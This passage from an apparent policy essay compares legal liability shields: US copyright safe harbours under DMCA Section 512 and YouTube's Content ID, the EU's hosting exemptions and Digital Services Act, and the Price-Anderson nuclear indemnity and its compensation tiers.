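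In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that only knowledge or awareness of specific infringing items counts against a host. The court said a host has actual knowledge if it really believed an item was infringing, and red-flag awareness if it knew of facts that would make the specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. A host also can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to re-examine what YouTube had known. The trial court ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014.

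The decision left copyright owners to find infringing copies themselves, which would be much harder for an independent musician than for Viacom. Viacom once sent a single notice covering about 100,000 videos, and YouTube removed nearly all of them by the next business day.

Veoh, a smaller video site, won on similar grounds. Universal Music sued it in 2007 and later sued several of its investors, including Shelter Capital. Universal argued that Veoh did more than store videos for users, because it converted uploads into a playable format and streamed them. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital Partners*. It also held that a general awareness of infringement is not enough to lose the safe harbour, and that the ability to remove videos does not on its own count as control under the statute.

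Veoh won in the trial court in 2009 but filed for bankruptcy in February 2010. Its founder blamed the legal battles as well as the economy. The appeals court first ruled in Veoh's favour in December 2011 and issued its final opinion in March 2013, by which time Veoh no longer existed as an independent business.

Veoh's case shows how a safe harbour differs from an immunity. AOL defeated Zeran before any fact-finding, whereas a host relying on Section 512 may have to produce years of emails and records to show what it knew and how it treated repeat infringers. YouTube, which Google had bought in 2006, could afford to do this, and the cost may have affected which video sites survived.

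### Content ID

YouTube won its case, but it had already built Content ID, a system that goes further than Section 512 requires. In the preliminary paper *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) trace the system to the Viacom suit and similar threats from music labels. Copyright owners supply reference recordings, and software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its audience or directs its advertising revenue to the owner, depending on what the owner chose in advance.

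An uploader who disputes a claim must first ask the claimant to reconsider, and the claimant has 30 days to respond. If the claimant refuses, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to drop the claim or send a formal removal request under the DMCA. The statutory procedure begins only with that request.

Very few claims get that far. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest figures:

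| YouTube in 2025 | Content ID | Public web form for removal requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rightsholders using it | 4,454 | 295,531 |
| Claims or removals | 2.5 billion | About 2.7 million (implied by the appeal rate) |
| Share that uploaders contested | 0.51% | 9.9% |
| Number contested | 12.8 million | About 267,000 |

Uploaders won 67% of their Content ID disputes, so roughly 8.7 million claims failed when challenged. That percentage is not the error rate for all claims, because people with good cases are more likely to object, and because a claim also lapses if the claimant does not answer within 30 days, as YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains. But the low rate of disputes doesn't prove that the other claims were right, since some uploaders will not know they can object or will think it too risky. EFF, a digital rights group, said of similar figures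 for 2021 that dissatisfied users had nowhere else to go.

Arnórsson and colleagues tested the system by uploading music whose copyright status they knew. The software was generally good at recognising music, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because the ownership records were incomplete or unverified. For instance, YouTube does not ask owners when a copyright expires. The system also flagged about 90% of works from major labels but only about half of the others. The researchers chose their uploads to test difficult distinctions, so the error rate for ordinary videos could be much lower.

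Of the 2.5 billion claims made on YouTube in 2025, only 10,698 reached the stage at which the claimant had to sue or let the video return. Fewer than 1% of those, or at most about a hundred, led to a lawsuit. Under Section 512, judges are supposed to settle serious disagreements, but on YouTube they almost never do.

Much of the system's appeal is financial. In over 90% of claims, copyright owners chose to collect revenue from the video rather than block it, and by the end of 2024 YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion. A system built to avoid lawsuits has become a licensing business, which YouTube and the owners would have reason to keep even if the legal threat disappeared.

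### How reliable are the notices?

Google's search engine received 734 notices in the first few years after March 2002, according to a count by Urban and Laura Quilter that the research centre CREATe cites. By late November 2026, copyright owners had asked it to remove 21.3 billion web addresses, according to Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*. More than five billion of those requests came in 2026, or about 16 million a day. The two counts use different units, since one notice can list thousands of addresses, but no staff could read even a small part of the current volume.

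The best evidence on the quality of notices is now ten years old. Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen services and notice senders. They also had legal researchers check by hand a random sample of notices from the 108 million removal requests that the Lumen archive received over six months. Most of those requests concerned Google's web search.

The interviews suggested three classes of service. Most were "DMCA Classic" services, which received few notices and had people review them. "DMCA Auto" services received so many notices from automated senders that they automated their own replies. "DMCA Plus" services went beyond the statute with filters or private agreements, as YouTube has with Content ID. Some smaller services feared that courts or lawmakers would expect such measures of every service.

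Nearly 30% of the requests in the main sample were of questionable validity. One request in 25 targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would mean about 4.5 million such errors in the full set. Others identified the work poorly, and about one in 14 targeted what might have been fair use, the American exception for purposes such as criticism and parody. Because the 30% includes requests that were only doubtful, the share that were actually wrong must be lower.

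In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, 70% were questionable. One person sent more than half of them, but the figure was still 36.8% without hers, according to a summary of *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. The senders were mostly individuals and small businesses, not software. Karaganis told TorrentFreak in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* that people make more mistakes than machines on average, but that automation produces too many notices for anyone to check.

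*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright Owners*, an article from Nova Southeastern University, objected that the sample was mostly notices to Google and so could not describe all takedowns. This is a fair objection to generalizing from the 30% figure, and the study's own interviews show how different most other services were. The title also points to Google's funding, a gift that Urban and colleagues disclosed. They stated that no funder had directed the work or seen the results before publication.

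The Fourth Circuit's prediction in *Zeran* was about half right. The largest services remove a great deal of material without looking at it, and the user's remedy, the counter-notice, seems to do little to correct this. The services interviewed called counter-notices impractical, and the two samples contained no sign of their use. But at the time of the study most services still read the complaints they received. Those that deleted on demand seem to have done so as much because of the volume of notices as because they feared liability.

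### The Copyright Office's verdict

In May 2020, after a study lasting more than four years, the US Copyright Office concluded that the balance Congress intended in Section 512 was "askew", to the disadvantage of copyright owners. In its view, courts had extended the safe harbours to activities well beyond simple storage, been too lenient about repeat-infringer policies, and read the knowledge condition so narrowly that red flags hardly mattered. The Office suggested that Congress clarify these points but did not recommend replacing the system. Arnórsson and colleagues note that it also recorded complaints that Content ID excluded smaller copyright owners.

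Digital rights groups replied that the Office had treated the law as a contract between two industries and had neglected the users whose lawful posts disappear. Defenders of the courts could also argue from the text that if Congress did not require hosts to look for infringement, a general suspicion of infringement somewhere on a site can't easily create a duty to remove it.

The Copyright Office is persuasive about red flags. If a host must be aware of a specific infringing video, it will rarely have that awareness without also having actual knowledge, and Congress presumably meant the two conditions to cover different cases. The Office is less convincing on the overall balance, because large copyright owners had by then obtained from Content ID much of what the statute did not give them.

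Urban and colleagues had proposed changes in nearly the opposite direction. They wanted to make senders swear that their infringement claims were accurate and to abolish the ten-day wait before material returns. In December 2020, Senator Thom Tillis circulated a draft bill that would have made hosts keep removed material from reappearing, much as a 2019 EU law requires of large platforms. Congress did not pass the bill. Congress last amended Section 512 in 2010, when it dropped the requirement that the directory of agents also exist on paper.

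### Cox v. Sony

The Supreme Court has since changed the bargain, although the text of Section 512 remains the same. Sony and other music companies sued the broadband provider Cox in 2018 because it had kept serving subscribers whom they had repeatedly reported for sharing music. Cox could not use the safe harbour because a court had already found that it lacked a reasonable policy on repeat infringers. In 2019 a jury awarded the companies $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 each, as Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

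The Supreme Court heard the case on December 1, 2025 and ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that particular customers infringe is not enough. Sony had objected that this rule would leave the safe harbours with no purpose. The Court answered that they are only defences, and that failing to qualify for one does not make a provider liable.

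Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the rule far too broad. She wrote that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability", and so have little reason to follow the DMCA. *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (Bercu, 2026) rejects such alarm and argues that the Court did not tell providers to ignore infringement.

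For broadband companies, Sotomayor seems to be right about the incentive. After *Netcom*, they worried about being liable for infringement they knew about, and *Cox* has largely removed that danger. They can still be vicariously liable if they profit directly from infringement they could have stopped, but the appeals court had already rejected that claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether they infringed or not. So a broadband company that closes a repeat infringer's account now loses a customer and gains little legal protection.

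Video sites and other hosts have more reason to stay in the safe harbour. They often earn advertising revenue from individual items and can remove any of them, so a claim of vicarious liability is more plausible. Section 512 may still protect them, because courts require more control to disqualify a host from the safe harbour than to find it vicariously liable. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most providers to keep following the DMCA for this extra protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could write its own standard for contributory liability or make some of the safe-harbour conditions compulsory.

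*Cox* is also an unusual test of structural lock-in, because it removed much of the liability but left the shield in place. If fear of that liability were the only thing sustaining takedowns, they should now decline. So far, takedowns at Google's search engine have not declined. Van der Sar's figures show that copyright owners reported another 3.4 billion addresses between early May and late November 2026. Google removed 2.18 billion of them, and a further 1.14 billion were not in its index. Reports fell in October and November, but mainly because one large sender cut back, for unexplained reasons. This evidence is limited, because eight months is a short time and Google still has to consider foreign law and its dealings with copyright owners. A better test will be whether broadband companies, which have the least left to fear, keep closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

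## Why did the EU keep its exemptions of 2000 when it rewrote platform law?

Two years after the DMCA, the EU adopted similar safe harbours and applied them to almost every kind of illegal material, from pirated films to libel. Husovec (2024), in *Rising above liability*, describes this as scaling up an American copyright rule into a general one. When the EU rewrote its law on online platforms in 2022, it re-enacted the safe harbours almost unchanged.

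### The directive of 2000

The liability rules were in Articles 12 to 15 of the European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000). A directive instructs member states to change their own laws, so national courts applied national versions of these articles.

Article 12 protects a "mere conduit", such as a broadband company, and Article 13 protects caching, both on conditions close to those in the DMCA. Article 14 protects a host that does not know about illegal material, or that acts "expeditiously" to remove it after finding out. Article 15 bars member states from requiring any of these services to monitor everything they carry or store. Courts can still order a service to end or prevent an infringement, even when the service owes no damages. In *Hassell v. Bird*, by contrast, Section 230 protected Yelp from an order to remove reviews.

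*Welcome to the Jungle*, an article on intermediaries and privacy in Europe, points out that the three protected functions resemble those in the DMCA. The EU left out the DMCA's fourth function, linking and search. Germany offered a European model, a 1997 law that excused hosts for other people's material unless they knew about it and could reasonably block it. Germany later had to revise that law to fit the directive, according to Hoeren's *Liability for Online Services in Germany*.

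National laws like Germany's were also the main reason the EU acted. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained in a later evaluation that a service operating across Europe had to obey the law of every country it targeted, and that several countries were writing new rules on intermediaries. Officials feared that small firms without good legal advice would not expand into other countries. They also thought Europe was falling behind the United States in online commerce.

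The EU wanted one liability shield instead of a different one in each country, so the directive harmonised only the exemptions and left national law to decide when a service is liable. A host that does not meet the conditions of Article 14 loses its exemption, but the claimant must still prove a wrong under national law.

### A defamatory post under both rules

Suppose a user of a local forum writes that a named baker knowingly sold contaminated bread. The claim is false, and the baker emails the forum's owner a link to the post and an inspector's report clearing the bakery. In the United States, the owner can ignore the email, because under *Zeran* the baker can sue only the user.

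In the EU, the email probably gives the owner knowledge of the illegal post. If the owner removes it quickly, the exemption holds and the baker cannot claim damages from the forum, even for the days before the email. If the owner leaves it up, the baker can sue the forum under national defamation law.

The result is less clear if the baker writes only that the post is a lie. For damages claims, a host loses the exemption if it is aware of facts that make the illegality "apparent", and the Commission considers that a borderline case generally does not meet that condition. The owner may still delete the post to avoid the risk, even if it is true. The directive gave the user less help than the DMCA does because it set no standard form for complaints and no procedure for a counter-notice.

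Member states filled these gaps in different ways. In France, a host had to act on a private complaint only if the material was manifestly illegal. Otherwise it could wait for a court order. Italy's statute required a host to act only on an order from the authorities, although Italian courts later held that a complaint from the injured person was sometimes enough. The same complaint could therefore have different effects in France and Italy, the kind of difference the EU had set out to remove.

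### Which hosts are neutral?

The directive's preamble describes the protected activity as technical, automatic and passive. That passage concerns conduits and caching, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended it to hosts in *Google France* (2010). Louis Vuitton and others had complained that Google let advertisers buy their trade marks as search keywords. The Court held that Google could use the hosting exemption only if its role was neutral, meaning it neither knew about nor controlled the advertisements it stored.

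*L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011) made the test more specific. A marketplace that helps sellers promote their offers, or optimise how they appear, plays an "active role" and loses the exemption for those offers, though not for the rest of the site. Advocate General Jääskinen, who advised the Court on the case, had argued that neutrality was the wrong test. He thought it would be "surreal" for eBay to lose protection because it guided what users put in their listings.

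National courts applied the idea inconsistently. A 2011 European Commission staff paper reports that a Paris court treated Dailymotion as a host even though it re-encoded videos and earned advertising revenue. A Hamburg court decided that YouTube had adopted its users' videos as its own, partly because it showed its logo above them and linked to related videos. A Rome court called YouTube a "digital broadcaster".

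The test also revived the problem that Prodigy had faced in 1995. If a host searched for illegal material, a claimant could argue that the search made it active. The European Commission concluded in 2020 that this deterred small services in particular from searching, because they could not bear the legal risk.

In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), a case about music on YouTube and academic books on a file-hosting service, the Court of Justice removed much of the uncertainty. It held that a platform does not become active merely by indexing uploads, recommending videos or scanning for infringements. The test is whether the platform knows of specific illegal items, which is close to the rule an American court had adopted in *Viacom*.

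### Two decades of reviews

Article 21 required the Commission to report on the directive by July 2003 and every two years after that, and to propose changes where necessary. The reports were to consider search engines and takedown procedures in particular. The first came out in November 2003. According to *Electronic commerce in the internal market* (2003), the European Parliament's summary of that report, experience with the directive was still limited but its effect on e-commerce had been "substantial and positive".

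After that the Commission fell behind schedule. It counted its 2011 staff paper as the third report, although the timetable called for a fifth by then. In 2012 and 2016 it said the directive's principles were sound but noted problems with how hosts handled complaints. In 2017 and 2018 it assured hosts that they would not automatically lose the exemption if they looked for illegal material, but this guidance was not binding.

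The reviews exposed the conflicting court rulings, but none led to an amendment of Articles 12 to 15. A duty to review a law puts much less pressure on legislators than a sunset clause does.

### What the Digital Services Act added

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022, and it became fully applicable on February 17, 2024, as *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* (2025) notes. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It kept the three exemptions and the ban on general monitoring, with two notable changes. A service no longer risks losing its exemption just because it looks for illegal material in good faith, which is roughly what Cox and Wyden wanted for American services in 1995. A marketplace cannot use the exemption against consumer-law claims if it led buyers to think it was the seller.

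Most of the Act consists of new duties, which increase with the type and size of the service.

| Service | Examples of its duties |
|---|---|
| Any intermediary | Publish clear terms of service and name a contact point |
| Any host | Provide a way to report illegal material, and give users reasons for removals |
| Online platforms, except small firms | Handle users' complaints, accept outside dispute settlement and give priority to reports from approved organisations |
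| Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce the risks their design creates, undergo yearly independent audits and give researchers access to data |

The 45 million threshold is about 10% of the EU's population. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. These duties are separate from the exemptions, so regulators can fine a platform that owes no damages for anything its users posted.

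### The alternatives

The European Commission's *Impact assessment on the Digital Services Act* (2020) found that the directive's core principles remained valid but some rules needed updating. Its annexes cover the other liability regimes the Commission considered. An immunity like Section 230 would let platforms profit from illegal material with no legal reason to remove it. Abolishing the exemptions would push platforms to screen everything and delete lawful posts, and would hurt small firms most, because they could not afford the screening. A European rule on when platforms are liable, rather than when they are not, would probably have gone beyond the EU's power to legislate for the single market.

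The EU could also have made the exemption depend on the new duties, so that it protected only diligent platforms. The Commission objected that this would make the duties voluntary. A platform that faced few realistic damages claims could decide that compliance cost more than the protection was worth. The objection is strong, and the *Cox* ruling has since put American broadband companies in much the same position.

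The Commission does not seem to have considered these alternatives with an entirely open mind. Agence Europe's *Online services, Commission confirms its intention to leave limited liability untouched* reported its position while the impact assessment was still a draft. The Commission's own scrutiny board found the policy options in that draft incomplete and underdeveloped. The final version discarded other liability regimes early, without assessing their effects in detail. *Digital services act*, an appraisal of the finished document, complained that important information on liability was in the annexes rather than the main text.

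### Exceptions for copyright and personal data

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive had already withdrawn the hosting exemption from some large platforms. It covers services that make money by organising and promoting large amounts of copyrighted work uploaded by users. These services need the copyright owners' permission. Without it, they are liable unless they made their best efforts to get permission and to block works the owners had identified, removed infringing copies quickly after a notice, and tried to stop them from reappearing. Services less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties.

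YouTube's Content ID already did much of this, so Article 17 mainly required its competitors to do something similar. Poland challenged the article as a threat to free expression. The Court of Justice upheld it in 2022, but said that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

The other exception comes from the Court. On August 1, 2018, somebody posted an advertisement on the Romanian site publi24.ro that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number (facts from SCL, *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*, 2025). The site's owner, Russmedia, removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. Russmedia had done what Article 14, taken alone, required of a host.

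In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) ruled that Russmedia was nevertheless responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and could not use the hosting exemption as a defence. Before publishing an advertisement with sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life or health, a marketplace must check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies, as PwC's *ECJ* explains.

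Lawyers disagree about how new the Russmedia ruling is. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls it a departure from long-standing case law because it requires checks before publication. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* argues that the Court only combined established principles. The legal texts support both sides, since the 2000 directive excludes questions covered by data protection law, while the GDPR leaves the directive's liability rules unaffected. The Court's reading is defensible because the exclusion is as old as the exemption, but it makes the exemption much less useful to a site that publishes personal details.

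The ruling could reach well beyond marketplaces. If the forum user had written that the baker had hepatitis, the post would contain health data, and the same reasoning might require the forum to check it before publication. Woods (2025) notes that commentators have questioned how far the judgment extends to other situations. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether such checks are practical for small firms or for sites with very many ads. Re-enacting the exemption as Article 6 of the DSA did not settle whether hosts must make these checks.

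### Lock-in or satisfaction?

The EU seems to have kept the exemptions more because it was satisfied with them than because it was legally locked in. Start-ups, telecoms operators and infrastructure companies asked the Commission to clarify the rules but did not challenge their basic principles. The European Parliament and the member states' governments also supported exemptions. The Commission cited a 2020 study that Husovec and Alexandre de Streel had written for the Parliament as evidence that the principles were still valid. It argued mainly from free expression and competition, and did not claim that too many firms had come to depend on the old rule. Article 17 also shows that the EU could take protection away from powerful companies when enough legislators wanted to.

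Some of this support came from firms that benefited from the exemptions. Google had told the Commission in an earlier consultation that running a video-sharing site without them would probably be too great a commercial risk. The Commission also admitted that it lacked robust evidence of how much the directive had achieved.

One of the Commission's arguments does suggest some structural lock-in. It warned that abolishing the exemptions would strengthen the largest platforms, because only they could afford to screen everything. This objection would have been weaker in 2000, when such platforms did not yet exist. If the exemptions helped these platforms grow, the exemptions had by 2020 helped create one of the reasons for keeping them.

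## How did a ten-year nuclear indemnity come to run until 2065?

Price-Anderson is the oldest of the four shields and the only one with an expiry date. The 1957 Act let federal regulators protect reactors licensed up to August 1, 1967. Congress has since passed five long extensions, and the deadline is now December 31, 2065. It also shifted most of the cost of compensation for an accident at a large plant from taxpayers to the owners of other reactors.

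### What insurers would cover

Nuclear energy was a government monopoly until 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to run reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Contractors on the wartime bomb project had often obtained federal promises to pay for nuclear accidents, according to *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study written for a group of energy contractors. The new private operators had no such promise.

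They could not buy enough insurance either. Because there were few reactors to spread the risk over, insurers formed pools in 1956, in which many companies each covered part of the same plant. A history from the Casualty Actuarial Society dates the first policy to March 1957. The pools could offer at most about $60 million.

The AEC's own 1957 study, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, examined the worst accident at a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. It estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage, more than a hundred times what the insurance pools would cover. A revision begun in 1964 raised the estimates to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The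 estimates rose mainly because reactors had grown.

The AEC thought such an accident extremely unlikely. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the AEC polled experts, who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. If the experts were right, the worst accident added about $7,000 a year to a reactor's expected costs, a trivial amount for a utility. But no insurer could check the probability, and no company could survive the loss if the accident happened.

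Utilities and their suppliers told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that they would have to withdraw from nuclear power unless Congress limited their liability, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted. The threat was most believable from suppliers, because a company that sold pumps to a nuclear plant would have risked its whole business for the profit on a few pumps.

### The bargain of 1957

The House passed the Price-Anderson Act in July 1957 and the Senate in August, with little controversy, according to EBSCO. Each operator of a power reactor had to buy all the private insurance available, which was then $60 million. The government would pay up to another $500 million for damage beyond that, and the act capped total compensation for an accident at $560 million.

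The cover also extended to anyone else who might be liable, such as the reactor's designer or a parts supplier. This is how the Act channels costs to the operator. A supplier can still be legally at fault, but the plant's insurance and indemnity pay the claim, and the victim has to deal only with the operator.

The cap was about 8% of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case. Representative Chet Holifield told a hearing in 1974 that Congress had "set an arbitrary figure" because it seemed practical and nobody expected an accident. Congress expected the federal money to be temporary. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that Congress foresaw a time when private insurance would make the indemnity unnecessary.

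The ten-year limit applied only to new licences. A reactor that gained protection before the deadline kept it for as long as it operated. If Congress had let the Act expire in 1967, every existing plant would have kept its liability cap and federal indemnity.

### Waivers and retrospective premiums

In September 1965, well before the deadline, Congress extended it to August 1977. The industry kept its $560 million cap. In return, the federal share would fall by a dollar for every dollar of private insurance above $60 million.

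A year later, Congress made it easier for victims to win compensation. In many states, a person harmed by radiation might have had to prove that the operator was careless, and some states set short deadlines for suing. There was strong resistance to replacing state law with a federal rule, so Congress made the protected firms give up those defences after any accident that regulators declared an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a substantial release with substantial damage outside the plant. This amounts to strict liability, since a victim would have to show only that the release had caused an injury and how large the loss was.

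The waiver also let people sue up to three years after discovering their injury, but no more than ten years after the accident. Because radiation can cause cancers that appear much later, Congress extended the ten-year limit to twenty years in 1975 and abolished it in 1988.

The next extension, to August 1987, took two attempts. President Ford supported the substance of the first bill but vetoed it in October 1974 because it let Congress stop the law from taking effect without presenting that decision to the president. The version that became law on December 31, 1975 introduced retrospective premiums of up to $5 million per large reactor, which owners would owe if an accident exhausted the damaged plant's insurance.

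Each new reactor therefore reduced the government's exposure. In 1978, the plant's insurance would have paid $140 million of a $560 million accident, the owners of 63 reactors $315 million, and the government the remaining $105 million. In November 1982 the NRC, which had replaced the AEC as regulator, licensed the 80th large reactor. Eighty premiums of $5 million came to $400 million, which together with $160 million of insurance covered the full $560 million and ended the federal indemnity for large operating reactors.

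This was good for taxpayers but did much less for victims. The cap stayed at $560 million for 25 years while prices rose. By Arceneaux and colleagues' figures, its value in 2019 dollars fell about 70%, from about $5 billion when Congress chose it to $1.48 billion by 1982. In 1975, Congress promised victims that if damage exceeded the cap, it would review the accident and take whatever action it thought necessary.

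### Duke Power

By then the cap faced a constitutional challenge, brought in 1973 by an environmental group, a labour organisation and 40 people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina. They won in March 1977. The ruling, published as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), held that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged irresponsibility about safety, and gave victims nothing adequate in exchange for the rights they lost. It also held that the cap placed the cost of nuclear power on people who happened to live near an accident, while society as a whole enjoyed the benefit.

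To be allowed to sue, the plaintiffs challenging the Act had to show that it was harming them, so they argued that Duke could not finish the plants without it. The Act's defenders answered that the plants would be built anyway. A Duke executive testified that he would recommend going ahead without the Act, but that several suppliers had said they would not take part. The trial judge found a "substantial likelihood" that the plants depended on the Act, and the Supreme Court let that finding stand because it was not clearly wrong. That required much less than proof that the nuclear industry needed the cap.

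On the main question, the Supreme Court reversed the ruling without dissent in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational, and found that limiting liability was a rational way to attract private companies. He wrote that any figure would be arbitrary in a sense, but that $560 million was acceptable because a larger loss was very unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one occurred.

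Burger also rejected the argument about safety, because the cap did nothing to weaken the licensing process and a utility that had an accident would probably suffer the largest losses itself. In exchange for the cap, victims gained an assured fund and the waiver of defences. Without the Act, their claims would have been unlimited, but the company might have gone bankrupt before paying most of them, and the first to win in court would have taken the available money.

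The last argument is the strongest. Unlimited liability is worth little against a utility that can't pay, and the Court doubted that either a utility or a component maker could pay anything close to $560 million. The reliance on Congress is weaker, because a later Congress can't be forced to keep the promise. The safety argument is only partly convincing. A utility wants to avoid destroying its own plant, but that motive is no stronger near a city, where an accident would harm more people, than in a desert.

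### Three Mile Island

The Act's only major test came on March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers' representatives arrived the next day and opened a local office on March 31, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*, which supports the Act. The governor had advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. By April 2 the pools had advanced money to 2,400 people for living expenses, without waiting for anyone to establish fault. Some families later returned unspent money.

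| Payment after Three Mile Island | Amount |
|---|---|
| Evacuation expenses, to 3,170 claimants | About $1.2 million |
| Lost wages, to 636 people | About $92,000 |
| Settlement fund for economic harm within 25 miles (1981) | $20 million |
| Public health fund (1981) | $5 million |
| All payments to claimants, including later settlements | About $42 million |
| Insurers' expenses, mainly litigation | About $29 million |

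The total of about $71 million was well within the plant's own insurance, so no other reactor owner had to contribute. Litigation continued until 2003. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million. Price-Anderson does not cover that cost because it excludes damage to the plant itself. The cleanup bill supports Burger's point that the utility would lose more than anyone else, at least in an accident where little radiation escapes. After the accident, the NRC required owners to carry separate insurance for on-site damage, now at least $1.06 billion per site.

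The quick payments to evacuees are good evidence that the pools could handle a small emergency, but little evidence that they could handle a large one. The accident also exposed a weakness in the 1966 reform. The waiver of defences applied only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the NRC decided in 1980 that Three Mile Island was not one. People who claimed that radiation had made them ill therefore had to show that the operator had breached a standard of care, which a federal appeals court set at the government's radiation limits. As of 2021 the NRC had not ruled on any other accident, so no victim had benefited from the waiver. The waiver matters less now, since almost every state applies strict liability to nuclear accidents.

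### Higher ceilings

Congress began work on the third extension in 1983. Five committees approved bills in 1986, but none reached a vote before the session ended, and the August 1987 deadline passed without an extension. President Reagan signed the final version on August 20, 1988, and it ran to August 2002.

This time victims gained a good deal. Congress raised the retrospective premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor and tied it to inflation. The figure was a compromise between increasing compensation and keeping the premium within what Congress thought owners could afford. Congress also made precautionary evacuations eligible for payment. Three Mile Island had led to more than 150 cases in various courts, so Congress let defendants or the NRC move all claims from one accident to a single federal court. For the industry, it kept liability capped and limited the retrospective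 premium to $10 million per reactor in any one year.

| Year | Plant's own insurance | Retrospective premiums | Federal indemnity | Cap | Cap in 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million | $5.0 billion |
| 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | None | $560 million | $1.5 billion |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.1 billion | None | $7.3 billion | $15.9 billion |
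| 2020 | $450 million | $12.9 billion | None | $13.4 billion | $13.4 billion |

The cap fell again in real terms after 1988, mainly because reactors closed. A plant that shuts down and leaves the scheme no longer contributes its premium, so the protection for people near one reactor depends on how many others are still open. Each plant's own insurance has not kept up with inflation either. In 2019 dollars, the pools' $60 million would be worth about $518 million, and the $450 million they offered from 2017 was worth $469 million.

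Congress also set up a presidential commission to study how to compensate everyone harmed in a catastrophe. The hardest problem was cancer, because a person who develops it twenty years after an accident can rarely prove that radiation was the cause. The commission reported in 1990 that many deserving claims would fail under existing law. But it also thought paying every exposed person who fell ill would make the industry pay for cancers it had not caused. Congress held hearings on the report but took no further action.

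The fourth extension was late as well. The NRC's authority to cover new plants lapsed for six months spanning 2002 and 2003, and again from the end of 2003 until August 2005. Congress then extended it to the end of 2025 and raised the premium to $95.8 million per reactor, with a yearly limit of $15 million that would also rise with inflation.

### How a claim is paid today

Suppose a large reactor releases radiation and the neighbours claim for illness, damaged property and the cost of evacuation. The plant's site insurance covers the first $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers, the only remaining insurance pool, provides this cover. Its members keep about two-thirds of the risk and pass the rest to reinsurers abroad and to a mutual insurer that the utilities own. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's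 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

If claims exceed $500 million, every reactor in the scheme owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million each. The scheme included 95 reactors in 2025, all of them operating except one at San Onofre in California.

- 95 × $158.0 million = about $15.0 billion
- Adding $500 million of site insurance gives $15.5 billion

If claims and legal costs exceed that, owners can owe a surcharge of up to 5%, which brings the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and caps the total at about $16.3 billion.

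Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, or about $2.3 billion across all reactors, so the second tier would take seven years to pay out in full. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' estimates for the worst accidents the owners had considered. The off-site costs ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion.

| Damage to the public | Site insurance pays | Each reactor owes | Yearly instalments | Left unpaid |
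|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $500 million | $15.8 million | 1 | Nothing |
| $6.05 billion | $500 million | $58.4 million | 3 | Nothing |
| $56.8 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | 7 | $40.5 billion |

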